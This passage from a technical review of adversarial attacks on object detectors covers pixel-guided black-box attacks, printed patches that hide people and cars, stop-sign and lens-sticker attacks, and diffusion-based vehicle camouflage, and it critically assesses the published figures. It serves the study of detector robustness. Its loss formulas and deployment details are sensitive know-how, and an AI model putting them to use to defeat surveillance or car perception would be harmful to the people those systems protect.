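where pᵢ is the position of a peak, αᵢ its height on the map and σᵢ the width of the noisy spot. This method also works with maps from D-RISE, a tool that ranks pixels by masking the image at random.

The table gives success rates on YOLOv11 in per cent, counting only attacks with an LPIPS of at most 0.05.

| Method | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Fabrication |
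|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Noise along the edge of the box | 10.0 | 4.4 | 23.1 |
| BlackCAtt, blended | 28.4 | 17.2 | 49.8 |
| BlackCAtt, peaks from D-RISE | 32.7 | 21.8 | 53.3 |

Choosing the pixels clearly helps, but random noise is a weak baseline. The comparison includes no established label-only attack, so it is hard to say how good BlackCAtt is for an attacker with this little access.

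### Adding BlackCAtt to Square Attack

When scores are available, BlackCAtt can confine another attack to the sufficient pixels. Navaratnarajah and colleagues did this with Square Attack, PRFA and Sparse-RS. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses random search to choose a small number of pixels and the extreme colours to give them. Each attack could run for up to 3,500 rounds. The first three columns of figures below give success rates on YOLOv11 in per cent, and the last three describe the fabrication attacks.

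| Attack | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Fabrication | Pixels changed (%) | LPIPS | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7 | 5.4 | 79.2 | 98.9 | 0.029 | 107 |
| Square Attack, guided | 24.0 | 1.3 | 70.4 | 5.1 | 0.011 | 23 |
| PRFA | 17.7 | 0.2 | 55.6 | 98.9 | 0.083 | 76 |
| PRFA, guided | 11.2 | 0.3 | 56.4 | 4.5 | 0.002 | 62 |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9 | 5.6 | 88.2 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 104 |
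| Sparse-RS, guided | 64.1 | 3.2 | 73.7 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 173 |

In the main result, guidance reduced the share of pixels that Square Attack changes from 0.987 to 0.072. The success rate stayed similar for vanishing and fabrication attacks, but mislabelling attacks succeeded only a quarter as often. The clearest evidence for the method comes from fabrication attacks with PRFA, where the guided version changed less than a twentieth as many pixels, by no more per pixel than before, and succeeded just as often.

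The query counts are misleading because they leave out the 2,125 queries that ReX uses. With these included, a guided fabrication attack takes about 2,150 queries, 20 times as many as plain Square Attack. Navaratnarajah and colleagues point out that one search serves all three aims, but plain Square Attack's averages for the three aims total only about 1,220 queries. (These averages must exclude failed attacks, which would run to the limit of 3,500.) Guidance therefore makes the perturbation smaller but takes more queries.

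Although the change to the final image is faint, the roughly 2,000 copies of the photograph sent to the detector, with different parts masked, would also be conspicuous to a service that looks for attack patterns in repeated queries. Panebianco and colleagues mention this defence.

Most of these results come from easy images. On images with several objects, which street scenes normally contain, Square Attack's success rate on YOLOv11 fell from 27.7% to 4.4% for vanishing and from 79.2% to 17.3% for fabrication, and guidance made little difference. Navaratnarajah and colleagues describe their results on such images as similar to the main ones, but these figures don't support that.

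RT-DETR resisted vanishing attacks better than YOLOv11 did. Against RT-DETR, Square Attack made objects vanish in 8.1% of cases and Sparse-RS did so in 18.0%. But Square Attack made RT-DETR report a nonexistent object in 93.9% of cases, a higher rate than for YOLOv11. The comparison is poor evidence about transformers such as RT-DETR, because the YOLOv11 tested was the smallest version of that detector and the RT-DETR was a much larger network. In the single-object images, 93% of RT-DETR's detections had a confidence above 0.85, compared with 49% of YOLOv11's, so an attacker had to lower RT-DETR's confidence further to make an object vanish.

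### Many tiny changes or a few larger ones

Guidance makes the perturbation smaller by one measure and larger by another. Suppose an attacker may change a 640 by 480 colour image by an L2 size of 3,840. The attacker can spread this evenly over all the pixels or concentrate it:

| Pixels changed (L0) | Share of the image | Change per value (L∞) | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 307,200 | 100% | 4 | 3,840 |
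| 19,200 | 6.25% | 16 | 3,840 |
| 1,200 | 0.39% | 64 | 3,840 |

At a fixed L2 size, changing a sixteenth as many pixels allows changes four times as large. Under the linear approximation used for PGD, if all gradients were equally large, the effect on the loss would be proportional to the average change per value across the whole image. That average is 4 levels in the first row, 1 in the second and 0.25 in the third, so the effect would fall to a quarter in the second row and a sixteenth in the third. Concentrating the change on fewer pixels therefore increases the effect only if those pixels have gradients more than 4 times the average in the second row, or 16 times in the third.

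On YOLOv11, too, the attacks that changed fewer values changed each one more. In fabrication attacks, plain Square Attack changed nearly every value by about 4 levels, while the guided version changed 5% of them by roughly 15. Sparse-RS changed 0.5% by roughly 150. The high success rate of Sparse-RS doesn't prove that a few large changes work better, because the L2 norm of its perturbation was also more than two and a half times that of Square Attack.

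Earlier sparse attacks used the detector's gradients. *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (2020) attacked one-stage and two-stage detectors while limiting the number of changed pixels. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors*, built a sparse and a dense version of one attack on CenterNet, which detects objects by their centre points. Suppressing only the detected points barely reduced mAP, because neighbouring points just below the threshold were detected instead. The attack therefore targets those points as well.

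People may still notice sparse changes. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, warn that the change to each pixel is typically large enough to be noticed, and they hide it in regions that already vary a lot. LPIPS averages over the image, so a few glaring dots may still score low. Navaratnarajah and colleagues report no test with human viewers. Panebianco and colleagues showed 127 people images altered by Square Attack with a budget of about 13 levels, and more than half of the ratings were "very much visible". Those perturbations covered the whole picture and targeted a classifier, but guided Square Attack makes changes of similar strength within its smaller area.

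### Where a perturbation becomes a patch

A faint change confined to one region resembles both a perturbation and a patch. Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, placed such changes in the background, outside every object's box. Their attack uses gradients to choose a few rectangles, enlarge them and perturb the pixels inside. They kept the PSNR within the rectangles at or above 35 dB for two-stage detectors and 30 dB for one-stage ones, limiting typical changes to about 4.5 and 8 levels on the 0–255 scale.

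On 2,000 COCO images, AP50 fell from 70.0 to 36.8 for a Faster R-CNN with a 152-layer backbone and from 46.6 to 22.3 for YOLOv2. Random noise in the same places had almost no effect. The attack works because a detector uses information from an area larger than the object, which also helps explain why BlackCAtt finds relevant pixels outside the box. The attack affected small objects most, and its effect weakened as the rectangles moved further away. The patches hardly transferred between one-stage and two-stage detectors.

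*IAP* (Invisible Adversarial Patch; Dutta and Zhang, 2025) describes a faint patch that covers part of the main object or its surroundings. Dutta and Zhang tested it on image classifiers and face recognition, not on detectors. The attack places the patch in an area that matters to the classifier but has enough texture to hide changes. It then adjusts the red, green and blue values together, so that brightness changes more than hue, and penalises changes where the eye is sensitive.

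With full access to four ImageNet classifiers, IAP produced the label "toaster" in at least 99% of cases. The patch covered 84 by 84 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. In a test, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a patch made with ordinary PGD and a budget of 16 levels. This is direct evidence that people can overlook a patch, which LPIPS alone can't provide. A version that estimates gradients from queries, and doesn't aim for a particular label, needed 12,000 queries and succeeded on 89% to 97% of images.

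IAP's patch covers 14% of the image, about twice the share that guided Square Attack changes, so area can't distinguish patches from perturbations, and neither can visibility. The clearest remaining difference is that a patch occupies one connected region, which an attacker could print. Dutta and Zhang report an average success rate of 70% for printed versions of IAP, again on classifiers.

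## From image file to printed object: stop signs and adversarial patches

An imperceptible perturbation requires access to the image itself, so an attacker who can reach only the scene can use a patch instead. For many deployed systems, this difference in access matters more than the attack's benchmark performance.

### Access to the image or to the scene

Attackers have the most control when they upload an image file to a commercial vision service, or to a website that screens pictures for banned objects, because they choose every pixel value. The service or website may still resize or recompress the image, which can remove much of a perturbation.

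A live camera is much harder to reach, because the attacker would have to break into the camera, its connection or the software behind it. They would then need either a universal perturbation or a way to compute new ones as fast as the frames arrive. An intruder with that much control has simpler options, such as replaying old footage or deleting detections from the output. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that digital attacks require full access to the images and are therefore useful mainly for adversarial training. Their argument is reasonable for live cameras but overlooks uploaded files.

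| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Systems that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of an uploaded file | The file before upload | Photo screening, commercial vision services |
| Perturbation of a camera's images | The camera's software or its link to the detector | Cars, drones and surveillance cameras, after a break-in |
| Patch | The object or a place near it | Cars, drones and surveillance cameras |
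| Sticker on the lens | The camera itself | Any camera within reach |

The publicly documented attacks on deployed detectors appear to be tests and demonstrations, and there seems to be no confirmed malicious use of either perturbations or patches. Koebler watched Simon Weckert demonstrate a patterned shirt (*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, 2026). *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes security researcher Bill Swearingen's patterns for clothing and car wraps. *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (TechSpot, 2026) covers a test on a whole car. The lack of known malicious attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a missed detection may leave no trace.

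### Stop signs and faces

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, tested the same kind of attack in image files and on printed signs. They believed nobody had yet fooled a detector, although Xie and colleagues had published DAG earlier that year. There was some reason to doubt physical attacks, since Faster R-CNN reliably detected another team's stop signs that had fooled a classifier.

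Lu and colleagues filmed 22 videos while approaching stop signs and took five frames from each. They computed the patterns from 12 of the videos and kept the other ten for validation and testing. Their attack treats the face of the sign as one flat picture T, which it maps onto the sign in each of N training frames. It then changes T to lower the average of the detector's highest stop-sign score:

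Φ(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ max_b φ(b, frame i with T)

Here b is a candidate box and φ is its stop-sign score. The picture changes by one brightness level per round, usually for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

A tiny change was enough to fool Faster R-CNN on a single image of a stop sign or a face. A pattern that also worked from other distances and angles had to be conspicuous. Penalizing L2 distance from an ordinary sign changed the pattern but didn't make it faint. With faces, a small perturbation fooled the detector on all 60 training images, but the detector still found 16 of 20 faces in a new video. With a large perturbation, it found 1 of 20.

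Lu and colleagues then made three stop-sign patterns, the third far more extreme than the others. When they pasted the patterns into video frames, including those used for training, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames with the first pattern, 10 of 110 with the second and 1 of 40 with the third. They also printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and filmed it while driving past. The table gives the percentage of frames in which Faster R-CNN detected the sign, calculated from their counts.

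| Pattern | Ordinary sign, trees behind | Printed pattern, trees behind | Ordinary sign, sky behind | Printed pattern, sky behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 72 | 27 | 60 |
| 2 | 92 | 43 | 35 | 49 |
| 3 | 92 | 17 | 63 | 49 |

(For pattern 2 in front of trees, the figures cover only the brighter of two prints, because there is no ordinary sign to compare with the darker one.)

Lu and colleagues conclude that only the third pattern works well as a physical object. The totals support this, since the detector found the first printed pattern slightly more often than the ordinary sign. But the totals understate the patterns' effect, because the printed signs were 30 inches wide and the ordinary ones only 20, and the detector usually missed the smaller signs against the sky. In front of trees, where it found nearly every ordinary sign, all three patterns lowered the detection rate. The third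 lowered it by far the most, so the finding that physical attacks need larger changes still holds.

Even the third pattern mostly failed at close range against the sky, where the detector found the sign in 48 of 51 frames. The patterns also transferred poorly to YOLO 9000, which detected the sign in 71% of the frames with pasted patterns and in half of those with the third printed sign.

Lu and colleagues suggest from these results that the way a detector predicts boxes is a natural defence. Their own test on single images contradicts this for image files, because a tiny change was enough to fool the detector. The belief that detectors are hard to fool with tiny changes is much closer to the truth for printed objects.

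### Why small changes are lost

A camera records less fine detail as it moves farther from a sign. Suppose a stop sign 76 cm wide carries a pattern of 400 by 400 dots, each randomly made 8 levels lighter or darker than the original. From 20 metres away, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and 640 pixels across records the sign about 21 pixels wide. Each camera pixel then averages about 360 dots. The lighter and darker dots mostly cancel, so the typical change is only 0.4 levels. From 5 metres, the sign is 84 pixels wide and the typical change is 1.7 levels. A pattern made of larger spots fades less because neighbouring dots change in the same direction.

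A printer also distorts the perturbation by replacing colours it can't reproduce with the nearest ones it can. An oblique view squeezes the pattern, so its parts no longer fall on the pixels the attacker computed them for. Changing light and automatic exposure can shift pixel values by far more than 8 levels, and the camera adds noise. A perturbation normally covers the whole picture, including the road and the sky. An article in the AI Incident Database notes that this can't work in real life, and that a car has many chances to recognise a sign as it approaches.

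Lu and colleagues tested one of these losses separately by halving the resolution of attacked images and then restoring it. Ten of the images each had a small perturbation computed for that image alone. Faster R-CNN missed the sign in all ten before the resizing and found it in all ten afterwards. With the first pattern designed for many views, detections rose only from 1 to 8 of 110 frames. Lu and colleagues suspect that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, which any disturbance disrupts, while large patterns work because the network recognises them as patterns.

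### How a pattern survives, and why it is visible

Patch designers build the expected disturbances into the optimisation. They paste the patch into many photographs at random sizes, angles and brightness levels, add noise, and adjust the patch to lower the detector's average score over all these simulated views. Two penalties usually accompany the score. The non-printability score measures how far each colour in the patch is from the nearest printable one. Total variation measures the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth areas over fine speckle. In general form, the designer minimises

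average over x and t of S(x, t(P)) + a · NPS(P) + b · TV(P)

where P is the patch, x a photograph, t a random change of view, S the score the attacker wants to lower, and a and b the weights of the two penalties.

The pattern has to be visible for two reasons. First, a faint, fine pattern that works in one view won't line up with the pixels in the next, so mainly large, high-contrast shapes survive averaging over views. Second, the patch covers little of the image. Under the linear approximation, and with gradients of equal size everywhere, a patch on 1% of the pixels would have to change each value by 800 levels to match a change of 8 levels across the whole image, but values only range from 0 to 255. A patch therefore can't rely on adding up small effects as a perturbation does and has to exploit some stronger response in the network.

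### The patch that hides a person

Lu and colleagues also tried confining their changes to a small part of the object, but this worked only occasionally on stop signs and never on faces. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, had more success with a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body. People are a harder target than stop signs because they differ in clothing, size and pose. Thys and colleagues therefore optimised the patch over photographs of many people, with YOLOv2 as the detector.

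"Fooling automated surveillance cameras: adversarial patches to attack person detection" compared three aims: lowering the score for the class "person", lowering objectness, and lowering the product of the two. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected in test photographs.

| Patch | People detected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58 |
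| Lowers class score times objectness | 39.31 |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46 |

The first figure is 100% because the detector's own output on the clean photographs served as the correct answer. Objectness was again the most vulnerable part of a YOLO detector. One of the patches that targeted the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. This supports the idea that patches work as recognisable patterns.

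All these figures are for patches pasted into photographs. Thys and colleagues show video footage in which the printed patch generally works, but they give no success rate, so the paper doesn't establish how reliably a printed patch hides people. The patch's position on the body mattered a good deal, and the patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. The paper is important as the starting point for later work on hiding people from detectors.

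### Cars seen from above

Du and colleagues tested printed patches against a YOLOv3 detector they had trained to find cars in overhead photographs. They tried to hide three cars of their own, filming one site from the tenth floor of a building (40 metres up) and another from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet on the car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the vehicle. In both cases, the attacker knew the detector's parameters.

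In June 2026, Woo and Lee returned to the same problem in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* and reported new digital results. However, their table of printed results cites Du and colleagues, and every value matches the 2021 figures, as do the total numbers of video frames. The physical evidence is therefore five years old, and the 2026 paper doesn't independently confirm it.

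The table compares the average fall in objectness, in per cent, that Du and colleagues measured with pasted and printed patches. The ranges cover different cars and conditions.

| Patch and site | Random pattern, pasted | Computed patch, pasted | Computed patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street (40 m) | 29 | 71 | 66 to 80 |
| Around the car, street (40 m) | 22 | 81 | 25 to 57 |
| Roof, car park (60 m) | 51 | 88 | 25 to 79 |

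At 40 metres, the roof patch lost little or no effectiveness when printed. The strips worked better than the roof patch in digital tests but worse in physical ones. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disturb the strips' alignment with the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

The results from the car park are less convincing. For two of the three cars, objectness fell by 49% and 25%, less than the 51% drop that a random pattern caused on screen. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison, so some of the effect may come from covering the roof. A car can also still be detected after its score falls. If it scores 0.9 without a patch, a fall of 25% leaves it at about 0.67, above the threshold of 0.5 that Du and colleagues used to select detections.

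Woo and Lee's digital tests also show that random patterns can lower detection accuracy considerably. A computed roof patch cut mAP from 56.22 to 5.98, and a random patch of the same size cut it to 20.01. Computed strips cut it to 7.46 and random strips to 27.28. The computed patterns were therefore much more effective than an ordinary obstruction, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with the clean score alone would suggest.

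Whether simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation improves a patch depends on the measure. Woo and Lee conclude that it doesn't, as Du and colleagues had found before them, and by objectness the patches made without simulated weather did do better in all six comparisons. But by mAP the patches made with it did more damage in all six. For the roof patch, for example, mAP was 4.10 with simulated weather and 5.98 without.

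The penalty for uneven colour had a clearer effect. Without it, the strips lowered objectness by 33%. With a moderate penalty they lowered it by up to 81%, and with the strongest penalty, which produced an almost uniform colour, by 47%. Some smoothness evidently helps even on screen, but too much removes the pattern the attack depends on.

### TriPatch: hiding pedestrians from newer detectors

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that if a patch targets only one score, the rest of the detector can compensate. Their patch, TriPatch, lowers three quantities at once: the confidence of "person" boxes, the overlap of those boxes with the real person, and the overlap of the most confident boxes with each other. They intend the third change to disrupt NMS and say it makes boxes more likely to delete one another.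 Less overlap should have the opposite effect, because NMS deletes only boxes that overlap. The formula also rewards lower confidence, which may be what helps.

The table gives the mAP in per cent for pedestrian photographs from the INRIA dataset, with each patch built using the detector it attacks. As in the 2019 work, the clean score is 100 by definition.

| Detector | Patch by the method of Thys and colleagues | TriPatch |
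|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 0.89 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89 | 11.98 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67 | 18.87 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39 | 6.19 |
| YOLOv8 | 16.24 | 7.42 |
| YOLOv9 | 15.78 | 6.95 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 28.40 |

TriPatch is stronger throughout, but only slightly stronger than a 2019 method on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. The older method also still works on detectors that appeared years later. On these photographs, every detector scored 45% mAP or lower against patches that were not built for it.

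More precise claims about transfer are difficult because the text and table in Yan and colleagues' paper differ on which detectors were the targets. The text is more plausible, because the table's headings would mean that patches built on YOLOv2 worked better against every other detector than patches built on that detector itself. If the text is right, Faster R-CNN was the most resistant, keeping 32% to 44% under patches built on YOLO detectors.

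For the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned 30 degrees to either side. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They describe the success rates as high, and highest from the front at 1 to 1.5 metres, but give the rates only in a chart. With 20 trials, 18 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%.

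The short distances are a more serious limitation. Yan and colleagues call 1.5 metres a far range for surveillance, but many cameras film people from much further away. At 6 metres, the same patch would cover only a sixteenth as many pixels. The experiment shows that a printed patch can hide a person standing close to a camera, as at a front door, but it provides little evidence about cameras that film a street.

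### Traffic signs and real cars

A sign's distance and angle change as a car moves, so a pattern has to work in most frames. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, point out that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road, but earlier attacks had worked only up to 12 metres and 15 degrees. Their own attacks worked up to 25 metres and 60 degrees on either side. One of their methods also disturbs the detector's internal features. To make detectors report signs that aren't there, they nested a pattern for short distances inside one for long distances.

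The highest success rate was 92.4%. Outdoors, the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against YOLOv3 and more than 78% of the time against Faster R-CNN. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% indoors and 72% outdoors against detectors the attacks were not built for. These are good results for printed patterns, but the attacks were tested on research detectors, not complete cars.

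*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that printed speed-limit signs, with changes designed to be less noticeable to people, consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues asked whether such results apply to cars in general. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide signs, built each separately on two surrogate models, and tested them on four recent car models from popular brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which made 30 combinations, and they ran each three times.

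The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, so they don't cover bad light or normal traffic speeds.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after it had disappeared and dropped it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If the car gets 20 independent chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability 0.9, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that invents a sign needs to succeed only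 once, so over the same 20 chances it would work in about 88% of cases with a probability of just 0.1 per chance. Real video frames are not independent, but hiding a sign still requires more successes than inventing one.

When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Memory can't explain why all the failed attacks on the road failed, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that an attack fooled has it. Poor transfer from the surrogates is probably a large part of the explanation.

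*Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* makes a similar criticism of physical attacks as a whole, arguing that none had been shown to work in a realistic test that combined changes of context, light and geometry without full knowledge of the detector. A patch removes the need to break into the camera, but an attacker who doesn't know the detector still needs the patch to transfer to it.

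### A sticker on the lens

An attacker can also alter what the camera receives without changing the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) did this to image classifiers. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to detectors with a small transparent sheet that carries eight blurred coloured ovals. The sheet covers the lens, so it affects every frame as a universal perturbation does, but like a patch, it is a printed object that the attacker has to put in place.

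The aim was to hide every stop sign while leaving other objects detectable. Nobody can align a sticker with individual pixels, so the optimisation adjusts only the position, size, shape and colour of each oval. The sticker mixes its own colour γ with the original pixel value according to its opacity α:

new value = (1 − α) · original + α · γ

If a fully red oval has an opacity of 0.4, a pixel behind it with a red value of 100 changes to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 255 = 162. This change of 62 levels is nearly eight times the usual limit of 8. Passers-by would see nothing unusual in the scene, but anyone who looked at the camera's picture could notice coloured smudges.

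Zolfi and colleagues first simulated the sticker on driving images with YOLOv5. At a maximum opacity of 0.4, AP for stop signs fell from 95.17 to 52.7. At 0.1, it fell only to 93.85, even though a pixel value can still change by as much as 25 levels. PGD does far more damage with changes of at most 8 levels because it sets the direction of change separately for each pixel value, while the sticker has only a few adjustable shapes.

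The physical test used a webcam with the printed sticker on it to film driving videos on a computer screen. The table shows the percentage of objects that YOLOv5 missed, counting only those it detected without a sticker.

| Sticker | Stop signs missed (%) | Other objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computed ovals | 42.27 | 21.54 |
| Random ovals | 20.57 | 19.27 |
| Plain red | 93.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain cyan | 98.9 | 81.6 |

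The computed sticker hid twice as many stop signs as random ovals did, with similar harm to the detection of other objects. Plain coloured film hid far more signs, but it also made the detector miss nearly all other objects. The simulated sticker also transferred fairly well, reducing AP for stop signs from 94.31 to 54.53 on Faster R-CNN and from 81.54 to 57.36 on YOLOv2. However, a webcam in front of a screen avoids the glare, dirt and changing focus that would affect a car's camera.

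Zolfi and colleagues tested a real car, a Tesla Model X, but only with plain coloured film on the lens. Red film hid a stop sign, and cyan film made the car display a red traffic light as green. This shows that a coloured lens can mislead a commercial system, but not that the computed ovals would. The attacker needs direct access to the lens, for example through the supply chain. In the webcam test, the detector eventually found the stop sign in most scenes, but too late to give a car much time to respond.

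## Small perturbations, patches and camouflage in one test: the 2026 vehicle study

A patch covers one part of an object, so it can fail when a camera sees the object from another side. Adversarial camouflage avoids this by changing the whole visible surface. In March 2026, Fang, Gong and colleagues, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, tested camouflage, patches and small perturbations on the same photographs of vehicles. Their paper, *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, reports that camouflage did far more damage than the other two. They also write that "object detectors are generally more robust to tiny pixel-level changes" than classifiers are. Their figures seem to support this, but they tested the three kinds of attack under very different conditions.

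### Designing a texture on a 3D model

Most researchers design vehicle camouflage in a driving simulator. The attacker puts a texture on a 3D model of a car, renders the car from many viewpoints and passes the images to a detector. The detector's gradient shows how each image pixel should change. To work out how the texture should change, the attacker must also know how each image pixel depends on the texture. The attacker can't get this from ordinary rendering software but can get it from a neural renderer, which is a network trained to imitate the rendering.

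Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, used this method to optimise one texture for five simulated cars at once, with YOLOv3 as the detector. The texture is a pattern of 64 by 64 pixels that repeats over the bodywork. Because they project it onto the car from three directions, it fits any vehicle. The optimisation minimises

L = L_detect + 0.25 · L_smooth + 0.25 · L_colour

To compute the first term, L_detect, the attacker takes every candidate box that overlaps the car with an IoU above 0.5 and multiplies its objectness by its confidence for each class. L_detect is −log(1 − d), where d is the highest product across all boxes and classes. Covering all classes matters because an attack on the "car" score alone might leave a box labelled "truck". The second term is a smoothness penalty like those used for patches. The third penalises colours far from the background's most common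 colours.

On simulated images, the texture cut YOLOv3's AP50 for cars from 90.67 to 19.52. A random pattern cut it to 70.01 and an unoptimised camouflage pattern cut it to 60.26, so an unusual paint job accounts for part of the effect. Making the texture blend in weakened the attack. In a separate test, YOLOv3 scored 20.21 when the optimisation included only the smoothness term and 28.22 when it also included the colour term.

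Suryanto and colleagues then put the texture on five other cars and tested detectors they had not used to build it. The table gives AP50 for cars.

| Detector | Normal paint | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to build the texture) | 85.98 | 66.93 | 22.55 |
| YOLOv7 | 92.54 | 85.65 | 41.55 |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.20 | 69.59 | 30.38 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.55 | 70.43 | 42.00 |
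| Deformable DETR | 83.83 | 47.77 | 14.69 |
| PVT (transformer backbone) | 88.59 | 78.42 | 51.54 |

Deformable DETR, a detection transformer, lost more accuracy than any other detector, including YOLOv3. PVT, which also uses a transformer, lost the least, so whether a detector contains a transformer predicts little about its resistance to this camouflage.

A texture can also fail when the rendering becomes more realistic. An earlier camouflage, FCA, cut YOLOv3's score to 52.05 in the simple renderer its designers used. In a more realistic graphics engine, the score was 92.28, because reflections on the bodywork hid much of the pattern. With ACTIVE, the detector's score rose only from 1.28 to 7.29.

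For a physical test, Suryanto and colleagues wrapped the texture around a one-tenth-scale 3D-printed Tesla. AP50 fell from 90.83 to 8.75 on YOLOv3 and from 95.00 to 48.75 on YOLOv7. Scale models remain common in such tests. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes an attack trained on 20,000 images and physically tested on 1:24-scale model cars.

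Camouflage for clothing has to work on a body that bends, so *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) renders a person in many poses, from many angles and at several sizes. On simulated images, its pattern made Faster R-CNN miss the person in 93% of cases. Without training at several sizes, the rate fell to 59%.

### Editing the vehicle in a photograph

Simulators offer few vehicles and scenes, and a texture optimised in one may not suit a real street. Fang and colleagues instead work on real photographs, using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and ControlNet, an added network that steers it. ControlNet receives the vehicle's outline, its pattern of light and dark, and a reference area whose appearance the vehicle should take on.

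The image-level method takes its reference area from the pixels just around the vehicle, so a car on gravel comes to look like gravel. With this method, a moving car would need repainting at every stop, so the scene-level method uses something common in that type of scene as the reference. On aerial images, for example, cars in residential areas come to look like houses, and cars in car parks come to look like trees.

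Training has two stages. The full loss is

L = L_structure + α · L_style + β · L_background + λ · L_adv + γ · L_colour

The first stage uses only the first three terms and no detector. L_structure keeps the vehicle's light and dark areas where they were. L_style brings the vehicle's average features, computed by a separate network, closer to those of the reference area. L_background, which only the image-level method needs, makes the generator reproduce the surroundings correctly. The second stage adds the attack. L_adv pushes the detector to classify the vehicle as background, and L_colour keeps the colours close to those from the first stage.

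Fang and colleagues separate the stages because an untrained generator often fails to draw the vehicle. The attack then seems to succeed, but only because the image contains no vehicle to detect. Once trained, the generator edits a new photograph in seven or eight seconds without further optimisation. Fang and colleagues paste the edited vehicle back into the original photograph, so no other pixels change.

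### The comparison

Fang and colleagues tested on 728 aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, from the LINZ dataset and 400 photographs of vehicles such as cars, boats and aeroplanes from COCO. The detectors were Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, which has a plain vision transformer as its backbone. Every attacker had access to the detector's parameters.

TOG and DiffAttack make small changes to the vehicle's pixels, and NAP and BadPatch put a patch on the vehicle. The last two rows of the table show results for the edited vehicles before and after the second training stage, averaged over the image-level and scene-level methods. All figures are AP50 in per cent.

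| Attack | LINZ, Faster R-CNN | LINZ, ViTDet | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 | 97.8 | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| TOG | 83.5 | 82.8 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
| DiffAttack | 98.0 | 97.5 | 77.7 | 83.2 |
| NAP | 89.2 | 88.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 |
| BadPatch | 96.5 | 88.7 | 73.8 | 84.4 |
| Matching style only, no detector used | 84.8 | 69.1 | 66.2 | 72.9 |
| Full camouflage | 22.9 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 15.9 |

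(In the paper's table on the effect of L_adv, the rows for the full camouflage are evidently swapped between the two datasets. The style-only rows must be in the right place, because one of the LINZ scores is higher than Faster R-CNN's clean score on COCO.)

The full camouflage is by far the strongest attack in every column, and ViTDet's transformer backbone does not protect against it. The style-only edits repaint the vehicle to match its surroundings without using the detector, yet on COCO they did more damage than any of the four rival attacks, which did use it. On LINZ, only TOG did slightly better than the style-only edits, and only against Faster R-CNN. Attacks that follow a detector's gradients should normally do more damage than edits that ignore the detector, so the most likely explanation is that something limited the rival attacks.

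### What held the small perturbations back

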